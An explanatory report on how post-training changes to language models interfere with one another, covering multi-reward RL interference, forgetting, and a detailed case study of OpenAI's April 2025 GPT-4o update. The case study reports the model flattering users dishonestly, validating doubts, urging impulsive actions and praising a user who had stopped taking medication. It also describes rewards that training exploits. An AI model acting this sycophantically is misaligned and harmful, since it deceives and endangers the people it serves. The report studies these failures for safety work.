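# How post-training changes to AI models affect one another, and how that limits safety work

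## Post-training, side effects and interactions

Post-training is the training that a language model receives after pretraining. During pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The resulting model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may answer a question or just as easily continue it with a list of similar questions. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions, use software tools and decline some requests.

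Developers pursue many objectives at once in post-training. An objective is any property they want to improve, such as accuracy, brevity, fluency in Hindi or the correct refusal of dangerous requests. A change made for one objective often affects others. This matters for safety because much of the work to make a model refuse harmful requests or stop flattering its users happens in post-training, alongside work to make it better at writing code.

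### How developers post-train a model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete post-training recipe that Amazon applied to a public pretrained model. The SFT stage used about nine million examples from 17 public datasets, covering chat, science, mathematics, code and tool use. The examples contained 44.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model learned to reproduce only the 27 billion on the assistant's side. After SFT, the model scored 88.3% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 83.0% for the finished assistant released by the base model's developer, but it trailed that assistant by almost six points on a test of graduate-level science.

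Imitation teaches a model what a good response looks like, but not which of two plausible responses is better. Preference optimisation adds that information. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training item consists of a question, a preferred response and a less preferred one (*WildTrace*, 2026). Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

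In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. The signal can come from an automatic check. In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, for example, a program ran the model's code against up to 50 tests and gave a score of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. Where no such check exists, developers use a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer, or have another language model grade the response against a list of criteria. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic sequence as SFT, then a reward model built from human comparisons, then RL against that reward model. The last step usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those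 of a reference model.

A commercial training run combines several signals. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company lists what it tries to reward: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. In the simplest scheme the total score of a response is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

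where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight the developer gives it. A new signal therefore changes the relative influence of the old ones, even if nobody touches their weights.

Developers arrange these ingredients differently. Chang and colleagues ran seven RL stages one after another, from reasoning and coding to open-ended conversation. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on 21 RL environments at once, including safety, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). An environment is a set of tasks together with its scorer. For the successor model, NVIDIA added on-policy distillation after joint RL, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It branched off specialist copies for software tasks, reasoning, vision and conversation, then trained a single student model on the student's own responses to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist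 assigned to each token.

As of 2025, OpenAI evaluated a candidate model after post-training by running sets of test questions and safety evaluations and having experienced staff talk to it. Then it gave the model to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares the new version with the old, before deciding whether to launch. OpenAI repeated this cycle often, making five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each update typically combined many small adjustments that OpenAI had tested separately.

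### One set of weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training does not set aside separate weights for refusals or for Hindi. Even Rufus-Air, which uses only 12 billion of its 106 billion weights for any given token, does not reserve particular weights for particular objectives. Chang and colleagues conclude that running a stage early in their pipeline does not protect its gains, because every later stage updates the same weights.

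A little calculus shows what sharing implies. Let Y be a measured behaviour, say the share of answers that contain flattery, and let δ be a small update to the weights. The change in Y is then approximately

ΔY ≈ ∇Y · δ,

where ∇Y, the gradient, is the direction in weight space along which Y rises fastest. The update leaves Y alone only if it is perpendicular to that direction. A developer chooses δ to raise a reward, and ordinary training does nothing to make it perpendicular to the gradients of behaviours that nobody scores. The formula does not imply that every disturbance is large. In a space of billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Trouble is likelier where two behaviours draw on the same internal machinery, as politeness and flattery plausibly do.

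One conversation may call for Hindi, working code and a refusal, so although developers could avoid sharing by training a separate model for each objective, those models would not fit the way people use them. A model that refuses well only in its "refusal mode" would be of little use.

Engineers recognised the general problem well before chatbots. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summed up experience at Google in the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a prediction system with many input variables, for example, changing the distribution of one may shift the learned importance of all the others. The paper extended the principle to training settings and data selection. Engineers can isolate components in ordinary software, but a learned system mixes its inputs together. One remedy the paper considered was to keep separate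 models and combine their outputs, which suits problems that divide naturally into parts. The principle gives engineers a reason to look for side effects elsewhere in a system but no way to estimate their size, which determines whether they matter for safety work.

### Side effects

A side effect is a shift in performance on one objective caused by a change aimed at another. Side effects can be beneficial or harmful. When Chang and colleagues trained their model to follow instructions, its science score rose by 3.2 points, although that stage did not target science, and its score on a mathematics competition fell by 1.2 points.

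Shifts of that size could be noise. The competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and repeated runs of an earlier checkpoint on it differed by 4.6 points. The science score is not much more reliable, since the same instruction-following checkpoint scored 71.1 in one evaluation and 73.4 in another. Other side effects are much too large to be noise. NVIDIA found that training on a single RL environment caused severe losses on unrelated tests, while training on all 21 environments together gave stable gains.

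Training for one objective can also harm another without the reverse being true. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that RL for instruction following could lower a model's human preference scores, whereas their later training on human preference barely affected instruction following. So they trained instruction following first and let the preference training restore the scores. This asymmetry depended on the model always writing out its reasoning before answering. When the preference training also included responses without such reasoning, instruction following fell significantly. It is therefore safer to attribute a side effect to a particular training change than to a pair of objectives.

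Side effects differ from regressions, although the two often coincide. A regression is a loss compared with an earlier version, and anyone with both versions can observe it. For example, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, but held to what it believed less often when pressured to state something false. Calling that loss a side effect would be a claim about its cause. To support that claim, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without the suspected change and measure the difference.

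### Interactions

Two changes can each have a side effect, or none, and still produce something unexpected together. Let A and B be two changes to a training run and Y a measured behaviour. The interaction between them is

Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither).

Statisticians use the same quantity for trials that test two treatments at once, as in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*.

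In an invented example, a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers before either of two changes is made. The rate is 11% with change A alone, 12% with change B alone, and 25% with both. A adds one percentage point by itself and B adds two, so if the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 13%. The interaction is the remaining 12 points (25 − 11 − 12 + 10). Equivalently, A adds 1 point without B and 13 points with B.

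If the developer in the example rejected any change that raised flattery by more than three points, A and B would both pass when tested separately. Side effects can also exceed a limit without interacting. For example, five changes that each add two points would double the rate from 10% to 20%. But a developer who has measured those five effects can add them up before training the combined model. An interaction is the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects, so finding it requires a model trained with the changes together.

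Detecting an interaction also requires more data than detecting a side effect, because the estimate combines the errors of four measurements. With 1,000 graded answers from each of the four invented models, the standard error of the interaction would be about 2.2 points. The 12-point interaction would be easy to detect, but a 2-point interaction would not. Differences between repeated training runs add further uncertainty.

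Whether two changes interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or ratios. In another invented example, flattery rises from 10% to 20% with either change alone and to 40% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts only 30%, so the changes interact by 10 percentage points. But each change doubles the rate, and doubling it twice gives 40%, so they do not interact when measured in ratios. Percentage points are usually better when the concern is how many users receive a bad answer. The choice hardly matters in the first example, because multiplying the separate effects predicts 13.2%, which is still far below 25%.

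Changes to a model do not always interact strongly. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports an unusually careful test of five changes to the architecture and training algorithm of small language models. The experimenters trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each twice. Training only half of the combinations saved computing time but made some effects impossible to tell apart. The largest gains mostly combined, though smaller interactions also appeared in both repetitions. Because the test did not involve post-training and measured only prediction error, it is only a loose guide to how post-training would affect flattery or refusal.

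### Forgetting and trade-offs

Forgetting is a side effect in which later training erodes what earlier training taught. If a new reward signal makes a model flatter users, the flattery is a side effect, but it counts as forgetting only if an earlier stage had taught the model to avoid it.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures forgetting as the score after a later stage minus the score just after the stage that taught the skill. A model was trained on logic, then mathematics, then code. Its score on one set of logic tasks was 34.3 after the logic stage, rose to 43.2 by the start of the code stage, and then fell to 30.6. The drop during the code stage was 12.6 points, but the loss since the end of the logic stage was only 3.7. On a different logic test, much of the apparent forgetting came from the format of the answers. The scoring program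 read only a line containing "answer." and the model had stopped writing one reliably. This matters much less to a user than losing the ability to reason.

What counts as forgetting also depends on what one measures. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, habits or reliability. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal material, its scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following changed by less than 1%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed that drop. Across seven models, training on example responses caused the most drift. DPO caused less, and applying it afterwards restored part of what the models had lost.

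If a developer can restore a lost ability while keeping the gain that came with the loss, the loss was not necessary. A trade-off between two objectives is unavoidable when no available model does better on both. The conflict that Yang and colleagues found between instruction following and human preference looked as if it might be unavoidable. But after distillation and further training, their final model scored 82.9% on an instruction-following test, close to the 83.1% it had reached right after the stage devoted to that skill. On a test of human preference with hard prompts, it scored 88.2, compared with 71.5 for the checkpoint where their distillation comparison started. Most of the apparent conflict came from the stage of training, and better training removed it.

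This pattern goes back to the first widely used assistants. In 2022, researchers found that training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human preferences lowered some of its benchmark scores. According to the overview *Large Language Models* (2026), mixing in pretraining updates reduced these drops without making raters like the responses less, but some of the drops remained.

Some conflicts have been harder to resolve. Thede and colleagues tried general constraints on how far training could move a model, but these reduced forgetting only by also reducing the benefit of the training. This may be a true trade-off or a limitation of the methods they tried. The word "available" in the definition matters because a trade-off that every developer faces this year can disappear when someone finds a better training method.

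### Is there a limit on safety changes?

Coupling means that a developer cannot change objectives independently, because of side effects, interactions or both. How much this matters in practice depends on how many changes the developer wants to make at once. A model generation is one released version with its own post-training run, and a safety team may want that run to include better refusals, less flattery and more honest reports of failed work, among other changes. If the effects simply added up, the team could test each change alone and keep adding changes until their total side effects became too large. With interactions, separate tests no longer show whether the combined model will behave as intended, and each further change doubles the number of possible combinations. But most of those combinations may be harmless, and developers can repair some of the damage they find. It is therefore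 unclear whether coupling caps the number of safety changes that a developer can put into one model generation.

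## Training on several rewards at once

Coupling can arise in a single RL run that combines several rewards into one score. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) found that as training raised this score, easy objectives often kept improving while a harder one declined. They call this cross-objective interference. It was common in some models and rare in others trained the same way.

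### From several rewards to one score

Suppose a developer scores answers to mathematics problems with a weighted sum of three pass/fail rewards: accuracy (weight 0.3), brevity (0.5) and clarity (0.2). A correct and clear but long answer scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A short and clear but wrong answer scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so training favours the wrong answer. With equal weights the two would tie, and training would not favour the correct one. A short, clear and correct answer would beat both, but a model that needs to reason at length may rarely write one.

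Many RL algorithms then rescale the sum. In GRPO, a widely used one, the model writes several responses to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this step can discard information. For example, with two responses and two pass/fail rewards, if one response fails both checks, the other gets a rescaled score of 0.71 whether it passes one check or both. Rescaling each reward before adding them gives 1.41 for passing both checks and 0.71 for passing one. When a small model was trained to use software tools, this change raised its average accuracy from 30% to 33% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76% to 81%.

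### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derived a condition for an objective to improve during such training. It relies on covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Let s be the combined score, rₘ the reward on objective m and η the step size. After a small training step, the average reward on objective m changes by approximately

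Δrₘ ≈ η · Cov(rₘ, s).

In the law, the covariance is calculated across the model's own responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. Objective m improves if responses with high combined scores tend to score high on m, and declines if they tend to score low.

The law follows from an idealised training step that maximises the average combined score s minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. This step multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(ηs). For small η, the factor is about 1 + η(s − s̄), where s̄ is the average of s. The average of rₘ therefore changes by about η times the average of rₘ(s − s̄), which is the covariance of rₘ and s.

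The mathematics example shows the law at work. Suppose the model gives the short, wrong answer with probability 0.3 and the long, correct one with probability 0.7, so its accuracy is 0.7. The covariance of accuracy with the combined score is

0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − 0) × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.042.

With a step size of 1, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.042. The exact update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^0.2, which raises its probability to about 0.344, so accuracy falls by about 0.044. After ten such steps, accuracy is near 0.24. Repeating the first prediction ten times would give 0.28 instead, which is too high because the covariance changes as the wrong answer becomes more common. Over the same ten steps, the average combined score rises from 0.56 to 0.65, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the fall in accuracy.

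Accuracy's covariance with a weighted sum of rewards splits into one part for each reward. In the example, accuracy's covariance with itself contributes 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063, and its covariance with brevity contributes −0.5 × 0.21 = −0.105. Clarity contributes nothing because both answers are clear. Accuracy declines because brevity has the larger weight and the model's short answers are the wrong ones. If the model learned to write short, correct answers, the total could become positive with the same weights.

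The derivation holds even if rₘ isn't part of the combined score. rₘ could be any measurable behaviour, such as flattery, so the law also describes side effects on behaviours that the developer never scored. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this wider question by introducing a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL.

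### How often objectives interfered

Lu and Jiang compared nine established ways of combining objectives. Five combine the rewards themselves, for instance with fixed weights or weights adjusted during training. The other four compute a separate update direction for each objective and combine the directions. The main task was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which they kept 100 for testing. An answer counted as accurate if its final result matched the reference, clear if it gave a result and set out its steps, and concise if it was shorter than the average length of all responses so far in training. That average falls as the model's answers get shorter, so the conciseness target becomes stricter during training.

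They counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than both the noise between evaluations and 15% of its range while another objective improved. They applied the nine methods and a new one of their own to three small models, using a basic RL algorithm called REINFORCE. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. Eighteen of those runs used one of two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba. With GRPO, interference appeared in 21 of 30 runs, again nearly all on the Qwen2.5 models.

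Because a fall from a peak could simply reflect unstable training, Lu and Jiang also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone. Accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.535 when it was the only reward, and to 0.359 with all three. The model still learned a good deal of mathematics in joint training, but the extra rewards lowered its final accuracy by about 18 points. Its answers averaged 505 tokens after training on accuracy alone but 113 after joint training, which leaves little room to work through a competition problem.

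The same runs give a rough estimate of how the rewards interact. The accuracy reward alone added 51.5 points of accuracy and the clarity reward alone added 11.4, while the conciseness reward alone removed the 2 points the model started with. These effects sum to 60.9 points, but joint training added only 33.9. The 27-point shortfall is partly due to the model's low starting accuracy, which left the conciseness reward almost nothing to remove. On a model that already solved half the problems, the conciseness reward alone might have lowered accuracy much more.

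With equal weights, results on other tasks ranged from no interference to collapse:

| Task | Objective | Start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Accuracy | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Accuracy | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | Pass rate | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| News summaries (XSum) | Coverage | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

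The Python programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the summaries from 44 tokens to about 4. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the model's instruction-following score rose by 0.19 while its helpfulness score fell by 0.04.

Some of these conflicts were built into the rewards. The helpfulness reward on IFEval was a word count capped at 150, so it conflicted with the conciseness reward. Faithfulness on XSum measured how much of a summary's wording also appeared in a reference summary, and a four-token summary can score well on that while leaving out almost everything. Faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79 as coverage collapsed. The one safety task was uninformative because its harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training and measured toxic language rather than compliance with unsafe requests. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about accuracy and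 length than about refusals.

The covariance law accounts for only some of the declines. It fits the decline in helpfulness on IFEval, where helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score for 42% of training prompts. Accuracy on MATH-500, the pass rate on MBPP and coverage on XSum also declined, but their covariances were negative for few prompts (2% for XSum and almost none for the other two). Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the law describes a single small step. That cannot be the whole explanation, because many small steps with positive covariance should add up to a gain. One possible reason is that the idealised step adjusts the responses to each prompt separately, whereas a real update changes weights that all prompts share. Another is that Lu and Jiang measured covariance on training prompts but measured the declines on test problems.

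Engineers often look for objectives whose gradients point in opposite directions, but this more familiar diagnostic also failed to detect the problem. In the three models that Lu and Jiang checked, the gradients seldom opposed each other, and they became nearly perpendicular as training went on.

### Models that improved on every objective

When Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer Alibaba model, went through the same training, eight of the ten methods improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. With one method, the model failed to learn the task. Only equal weighting caused interference, with accuracy ending 0.20 below its peak. That interference may be partly due to chance, since the result comes from a single run and equal weighting caused no interference on this model under GRPO.

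Size does not explain the difference. Lu and Jiang also trained five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base but fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Two models already trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, ended less accurate than they started.

Lu and Jiang's explanation concerns whether training can stall before it reaches the best possible combined score. Let V be the average combined score, V* its best value and ∇V its gradient. Their analysis uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

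½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V),

where μ is a positive constant. Under this condition, a model far from the best score always has a sizeable gradient to follow. If μ is close to zero, training can get stuck at a solution that satisfies the easy objectives and neglects the hard one. They show that μ tends to be small when the model gives little probability to the best response, when even that response has a low combined score, or when the learning signals from different tokens cancel out. A model that already writes some short, clear and correct answers should therefore have an advantage.

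This is still a hypothesis, because Lu and Jiang did not calculate μ for real models, as some of the quantities require too much computation. Even a large μ would not protect accuracy, since the combined score can reach its maximum while accuracy falls, as in the two-answer example. Answer length may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. Qwen3-8B-Base still used about 650 tokens per answer at the end of training, while the other large models' answers had shrunk to about 100. When equal weighting shortened Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers to about 210 tokens, its accuracy fell too.

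Training a Qwen3 model on two rewards can also improve one while worsening the other. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for accuracy and for keeping its answers within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of answers over the limit fell from 71% to 3%, but accuracy also fell, from 63.7% to 54.6%. Accuracy rose slightly on three of the four other mathematics tests.

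None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion weights. Commercial models are usually much larger and train on a wider mix of tasks. NVIDIA saw stable gains when it trained on 21 environments together, which is one reason not to assume that interference becomes more common as developers add rewards.

### Adjusting the weights or redesigning the rewards

If an objective declines because its covariance with the combined score is too low, giving it more weight should help. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, does this automatically. During training, it estimates the covariance between each objective's reward and how strongly the current update favours each response. It smooths these estimates over time and raises an objective's weight whenever its estimate is below a target. It never lowers a weight, and if every objective meets its target, training continues with an ordinary weighted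 sum of the rewards.

The gains were partial. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the highest target raised accuracy's share of the total reward weight from 33% to 74%. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 0.149 to 0.101. But answers lengthened from 116 tokens to 189, and accuracy was still 10 points below the result of training on accuracy alone. Targets within the covariance's normal range made little difference. On the Python task, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, again with some loss of conciseness. It did not help with the news summaries, whose coverage lost nearly half its value within the first ten steps, before the reward weights had changed much. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a much lower target gave reliable gains, so a developer would have to tune the method for each model.

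Changing the reward weights can also have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, for accuracy and brevity. Halving the weight on brevity barely changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. They attribute this to the length reward being so much easier to earn that training maximised it first, whatever its weight. Lu and Jiang, by contrast, could easily steer the result on IFEval. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 33% to 45% increased helpfulness from 0.72 to 0.95 and reduced instruction following from 0.69 to 0.63.

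Liu and colleagues had more success with a reward that credited an answer for being short only if it was also correct. In the invented example, this rule would cut the wrong answer's score from 0.7 to 0.2 and leave the correct one at 0.5, so the correct answer would now score higher. Combined with separate rescaling of each reward, the rule brought DeepSeek-R1-7B to 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.1% without the rule and 55.4% before training. The share of answers over the length limit fell from 86% before training to 12%. The earlier loss of accuracy was therefore not an inevitable result of shortening answers.

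### Following instructions while solving a task

Objectives can also compete after training, when a single prompt asks for several things. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured how often extra instructions make a model fail at a task it can do. For each task the model had solved, they extracted five constraints that its answer already met, concerning length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added these constraints to the original prompt and ran the model again. The model's SustainScore is the share of these tasks it still solved, which would be 100% if it repeated its original answers.

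None of the 21 models did. Their average scores across mathematics, code and questions that require combining several facts ranged from 64.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 91.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Performance fell most on code, where GPT-4.1 mini kept only 50.8% of its successes, even though it followed 90.9% of the instructions on IFEval. Qi and colleagues separately asked eight models to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their solutions to mathematics problems. The models included the keywords over 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems. The first five keywords caused most of the drop in accuracy.

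The constraints cause only part of the loss. Because the test includes only tasks that the model has just solved, any change to the prompt can only lower the score. Qi and colleagues checked this on mathematics by lengthening the questions without adding constraints. They call the drop negligible, but the six models they tested lost between 2% and 7% of their successes, compared with 9% to 14% with the constraints. The constraints therefore account for roughly 3 to 8 percentage points on mathematics. Some failures were also formatting errors, such as a missing unit in a correct solution.

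Models can also have trouble meeting many constraints at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a test of 15 models with up to 12 constraints in one prompt. With eight constraints, one model met each of them about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. Some difference is expected, because even a model that independently met each of eight constraints 95% of the time would meet them all only 66% of the time. But the pass rate for individual constraints also fell as their number grew, which this arithmetic does not explain.

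SustainScore changes only the prompt, not the weights, so a low score does not show that training for instruction following damaged the model. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses that question more directly, reporting that specialised methods for improving instruction following typically reduce a model's general reasoning ability. The paper's own method, which spells out how the constraints in a prompt relate to one another, did not reduce performance on standard reasoning tests.

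Qi and colleagues made a preliminary comparison of post-training methods on mathematics, using models from the Qwen2.5 family. Models trained with RL for mathematics tended to keep more of their performance under constraints, while models trained by SFT to imitate long chains of thought lost more. At 7 billion weights, for example, the long-reasoning model kept 80.5% of its successes, compared with 86.5% for the standard assistant. But at 32 billion weights the gap was only 0.6 points, and on code the ranking reversed, with the 7-billion-weight long-reasoning model keeping 86.4% and the standard assistant 51.2%. The models also came from different developers, who used different training data. Isolating the effect of the training method would require training the same base model with each method on comparable data.

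## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The experiments above used small models and rewards chosen for research. The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them even when that was dishonest. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

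### A new reward for pleasing users

OpenAI tested the update's changes separately and then combined them, as it usually does. They included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

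The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone touching the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has a share w of the total weight and the primary reward has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

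0.3w > 0.1(1 − w),

which means when w is above 0.25. At a weight of 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.73 to 0.71. In terms of the covariance law, flattery starts to increase once it goes together with a high combined score.

A threshold like this can also make changes interact. If two new rewards both favoured flattery in this way and each took 20% of the weight, the candid answer would still win if only one were added. With both, the flattering answer would win by 0.74 to 0.68. However, OpenAI named only one new reward and did not explain how memory or fresher data would weaken the primary reward.

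Memory could also have contributed. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, predicted that it would make sycophancy more effective, because a model with more information about a user can better predict which answers will please them. The feedback reward would then encourage flattery, and memory would help the model tailor it to the user. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

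### The review before launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. They also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress.

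None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although sycophancy was against the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told *Fortune* (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

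Expert testers also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users with over-the-top language. They said the team also set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

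HH was one of a handful of candidates that had scored well on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore tend to do well in the test. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

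A sycophancy evaluation might not have been conclusive either. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agrees that OpenAI should have had one but asks what it would have shown. The result would have depended partly on what the update was compared with, because the version then in use was already sycophantic.

### The patch and the rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt for the behaviour, but OpenAI later said that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause and that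 the new prompt was a stopgap. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, but that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. This is a practical case of coupling, because OpenAI had no earlier version with those gains and less flattery, and so kept both. Since GG was already sycophantic, the thumbs reward, which was new in HH, can explain only the increase in sycophancy from GG to HH.

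### Did the changes interact?

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no ablation to support it. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and had not mentioned a combination of changes. Later reporting also points to a single cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that several teams examined what went into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

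In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) reached a similar view from outside OpenAI. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward model was too easy to exploit because RL tends to optimize the simplest of several rewards. Liu and colleagues similarly saw an easy reward for brevity dominate training.

This explanation could be right even though each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so the feedback reward could have passed its separate test even if it made the model more sycophantic. Passing separate tests is evidence of an interaction only if those tests measured the behaviour that later went wrong.

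Testing whether the changes interact requires models with different combinations of them. Three changes give eight combinations. The table shows invented rates of sycophantic answers under two explanations.

| Changes included | Feedback reward acts alone | Feedback and memory interact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Feedback | 30% | 13% |
| Memory | 10% | 11% |
| Fresher data | 10% | 10% |
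| Feedback and memory | 30% | 30% |
| Feedback and fresher data | 30% | 13% |
| Memory and fresher data | 10% | 11% |
| All three | 30% | 30% |

Both explanations predict 10% with no changes and 30% with all three. ChatGPT's users could compare only those two cases, so their experience fits both explanations. The most informative additional run would add only the feedback reward, which would give 30% under one explanation and 13% under the other. If the result were 13%, runs that paired the feedback reward with each of the other changes would show which one mattered. Ruling out every interaction, including one that needs all three changes, would take all eight combinations, preferably with more than one run of each. The update also contained other changes, so the real number of combinations is higher. Six changes, for example, would give 64.

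OpenAI may have been able to run the most informative comparison without any new training. It tested adjustments separately, so it presumably once had a model with the feedback reward but not the other changes. If it kept that model, it could have run a sycophancy evaluation on it. Part of the question about memory may not require training either. Lambert thinks ChatGPT probably places stored facts about a user in the model's prompt. If so, testers could compare the same model's answers with and without those facts.

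A side effect of the feedback reward is the simpler explanation, and the public evidence supports it better. But that evidence consists of OpenAI's statements and employees' recollections, with no measurements of the separate changes, so an interaction between them remains possible.

### Criticism of OpenAI's account

Much of the criticism concerned the decision to launch. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. Mowshowitz wanted to give those testers a veto. In its account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, which is a step towards a veto. Lambert was more sympathetic, noting that a release decision involves something like hundreds of signals, almost all of which had looked positive.

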